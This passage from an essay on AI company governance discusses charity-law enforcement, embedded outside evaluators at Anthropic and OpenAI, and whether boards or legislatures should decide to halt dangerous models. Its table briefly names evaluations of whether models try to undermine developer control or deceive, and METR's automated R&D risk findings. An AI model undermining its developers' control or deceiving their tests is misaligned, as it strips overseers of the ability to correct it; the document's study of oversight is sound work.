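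Their model is the Charity Commission for England and Wales, which can investigate mismanagement and remove trustees. It found that the charity Fashion for Relief had spent heavily on luxury travel and used only a small part of its income for charitable purposes. It also investigated the Cowesby Trust, whose spending had not furthered its purpose at all, and banned a former trustee for ten years from running charities.

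These cases show that a public authority can enforce a purpose, but an investigator needs little more than a charity's accounts to find spending on luxury hotels. To decide whether OpenAI should have held back a model, an official would have to judge evidence on which AI researchers disagree. Eldar and Ørberg compare the task to deciding whether a charity's commercial income is related to its purpose, which American tax officials already do. The comparison seems too optimistic, although the authority's job would be much easier if it asked only whether the board had examined the danger properly.

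They also doubt that American authorities could do such work at present. One proposal they cite would create independent state agencies with federal funding, so that an attorney general would at least not have to choose between OpenAI and local cases.

Their other main reform would require the nonprofit's board to be independent of anyone with a stake in the business, and to disclose who the outside investors are. No legal system currently requires either. American law is strictest with nonprofits that have a single large donor, but Eldar and Ørberg think a donor without a stake in the business is often the mission's best defender.

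The rule would be useful, but it would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because Microsoft's influence came from its computers and its offer to hire the staff. An investor can have both kinds of influence over a nonprofit even if the board is fully independent. At Anthropic, the people with the most votes are founders who also own billions of dollars of shares, so they are not the disinterested donors Eldar and Ørberg have in mind.

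### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began to let outside assessors work inside them. This could help outsiders, who can't otherwise see how well a board prevents harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and should not own shares in the company.

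Six people from METR now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

The first results show that this is useful but limited. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider had seen private evidence and publicly disagreed with the company about it, which nobody could do at a typical foundation-owned company.

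On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about this, Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

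Anthropic had a fair reason for choosing to withhold the evidence, because publishing a method for speeding up AI could make everyone less safe. But the committee was asking on behalf of voters, and it had to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not give them that access. The table gives the assessors' initial tasks and one limit on each.

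| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
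| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its first assessment covers only that run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks talking to employees matters because they can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal, which at least lets readers learn how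 much the assessors could not see.

Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. This may be the agreement's most valuable term, though it concerns the board more than the public. It means at least one outside group can tell the committee what it finds, including about an unreleased model, without going through the chief executive. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the work, but it must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access.

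Critics doubt that such arrangements are a real check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors get their power from the law, so a bank cannot send them home after a critical report.

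Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what the assessors have achieved. Their reports give directors, journalists and legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. However, the reports do not entitle a board to impose risks on strangers, and assessors cannot stop a model. Transluce itself writes that such work cannot replace public oversight. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including by funding them and keeping them independent. A legal right of access would remove the most obvious weakness, which is that the company being examined can change the terms.

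### Private boards and public law

A legislature has a much better claim than any board to decide how much danger the public should accept. Voters can remove its members, courts can review how officials apply its rules, and one law can bind every developer, so that a company does not lose customers by being careful. The claim is imperfect for AI, since the American Congress does not represent people in Brazil or India, but Congress represents far more of the people at risk than a board that appoints its own members does.

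Law could also strengthen the boards. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. The requirement would cover companies that never adopted a safety mission, and a later board could not quietly abolish the committee. The committee's members would be no more representative, though, because the company would presumably still choose them.

Voluntary arrangements also tend to weaken over time. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, uses the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure slowly destroys a company's social mission. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way. Anthropic made a promise to pause and weakened it within two and a half years.

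The case for private stop powers is that the law may arrive too late or miss the danger. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. A board can act the same day on a danger that no legislator has thought of, without proving that anyone has broken a rule. If it turns out to be wrong, it can release the model later.

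An AI company's directors can refuse to release a model they believe is dangerous, even if no law supports them and nobody elected them, because a board needs less permission to stop than to continue. Their discretion still has limits. A board could stop a model to help a favoured rival, or out of a fear that its own evidence does not support, and patients waiting for a treatment would be harmed by the mistake. The board should therefore publish its reasons as far as security allows and set a date to review the decision. It owes the people who depend on the product a stronger justification as the halt gets longer and as their number grows.

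A board also cannot use its mission to excuse a release that the law forbids. If a regulator ordered a three-month delay, the directors could choose to wait six months, but they could not release after one, even if they were sure that an early release would benefit humanity.
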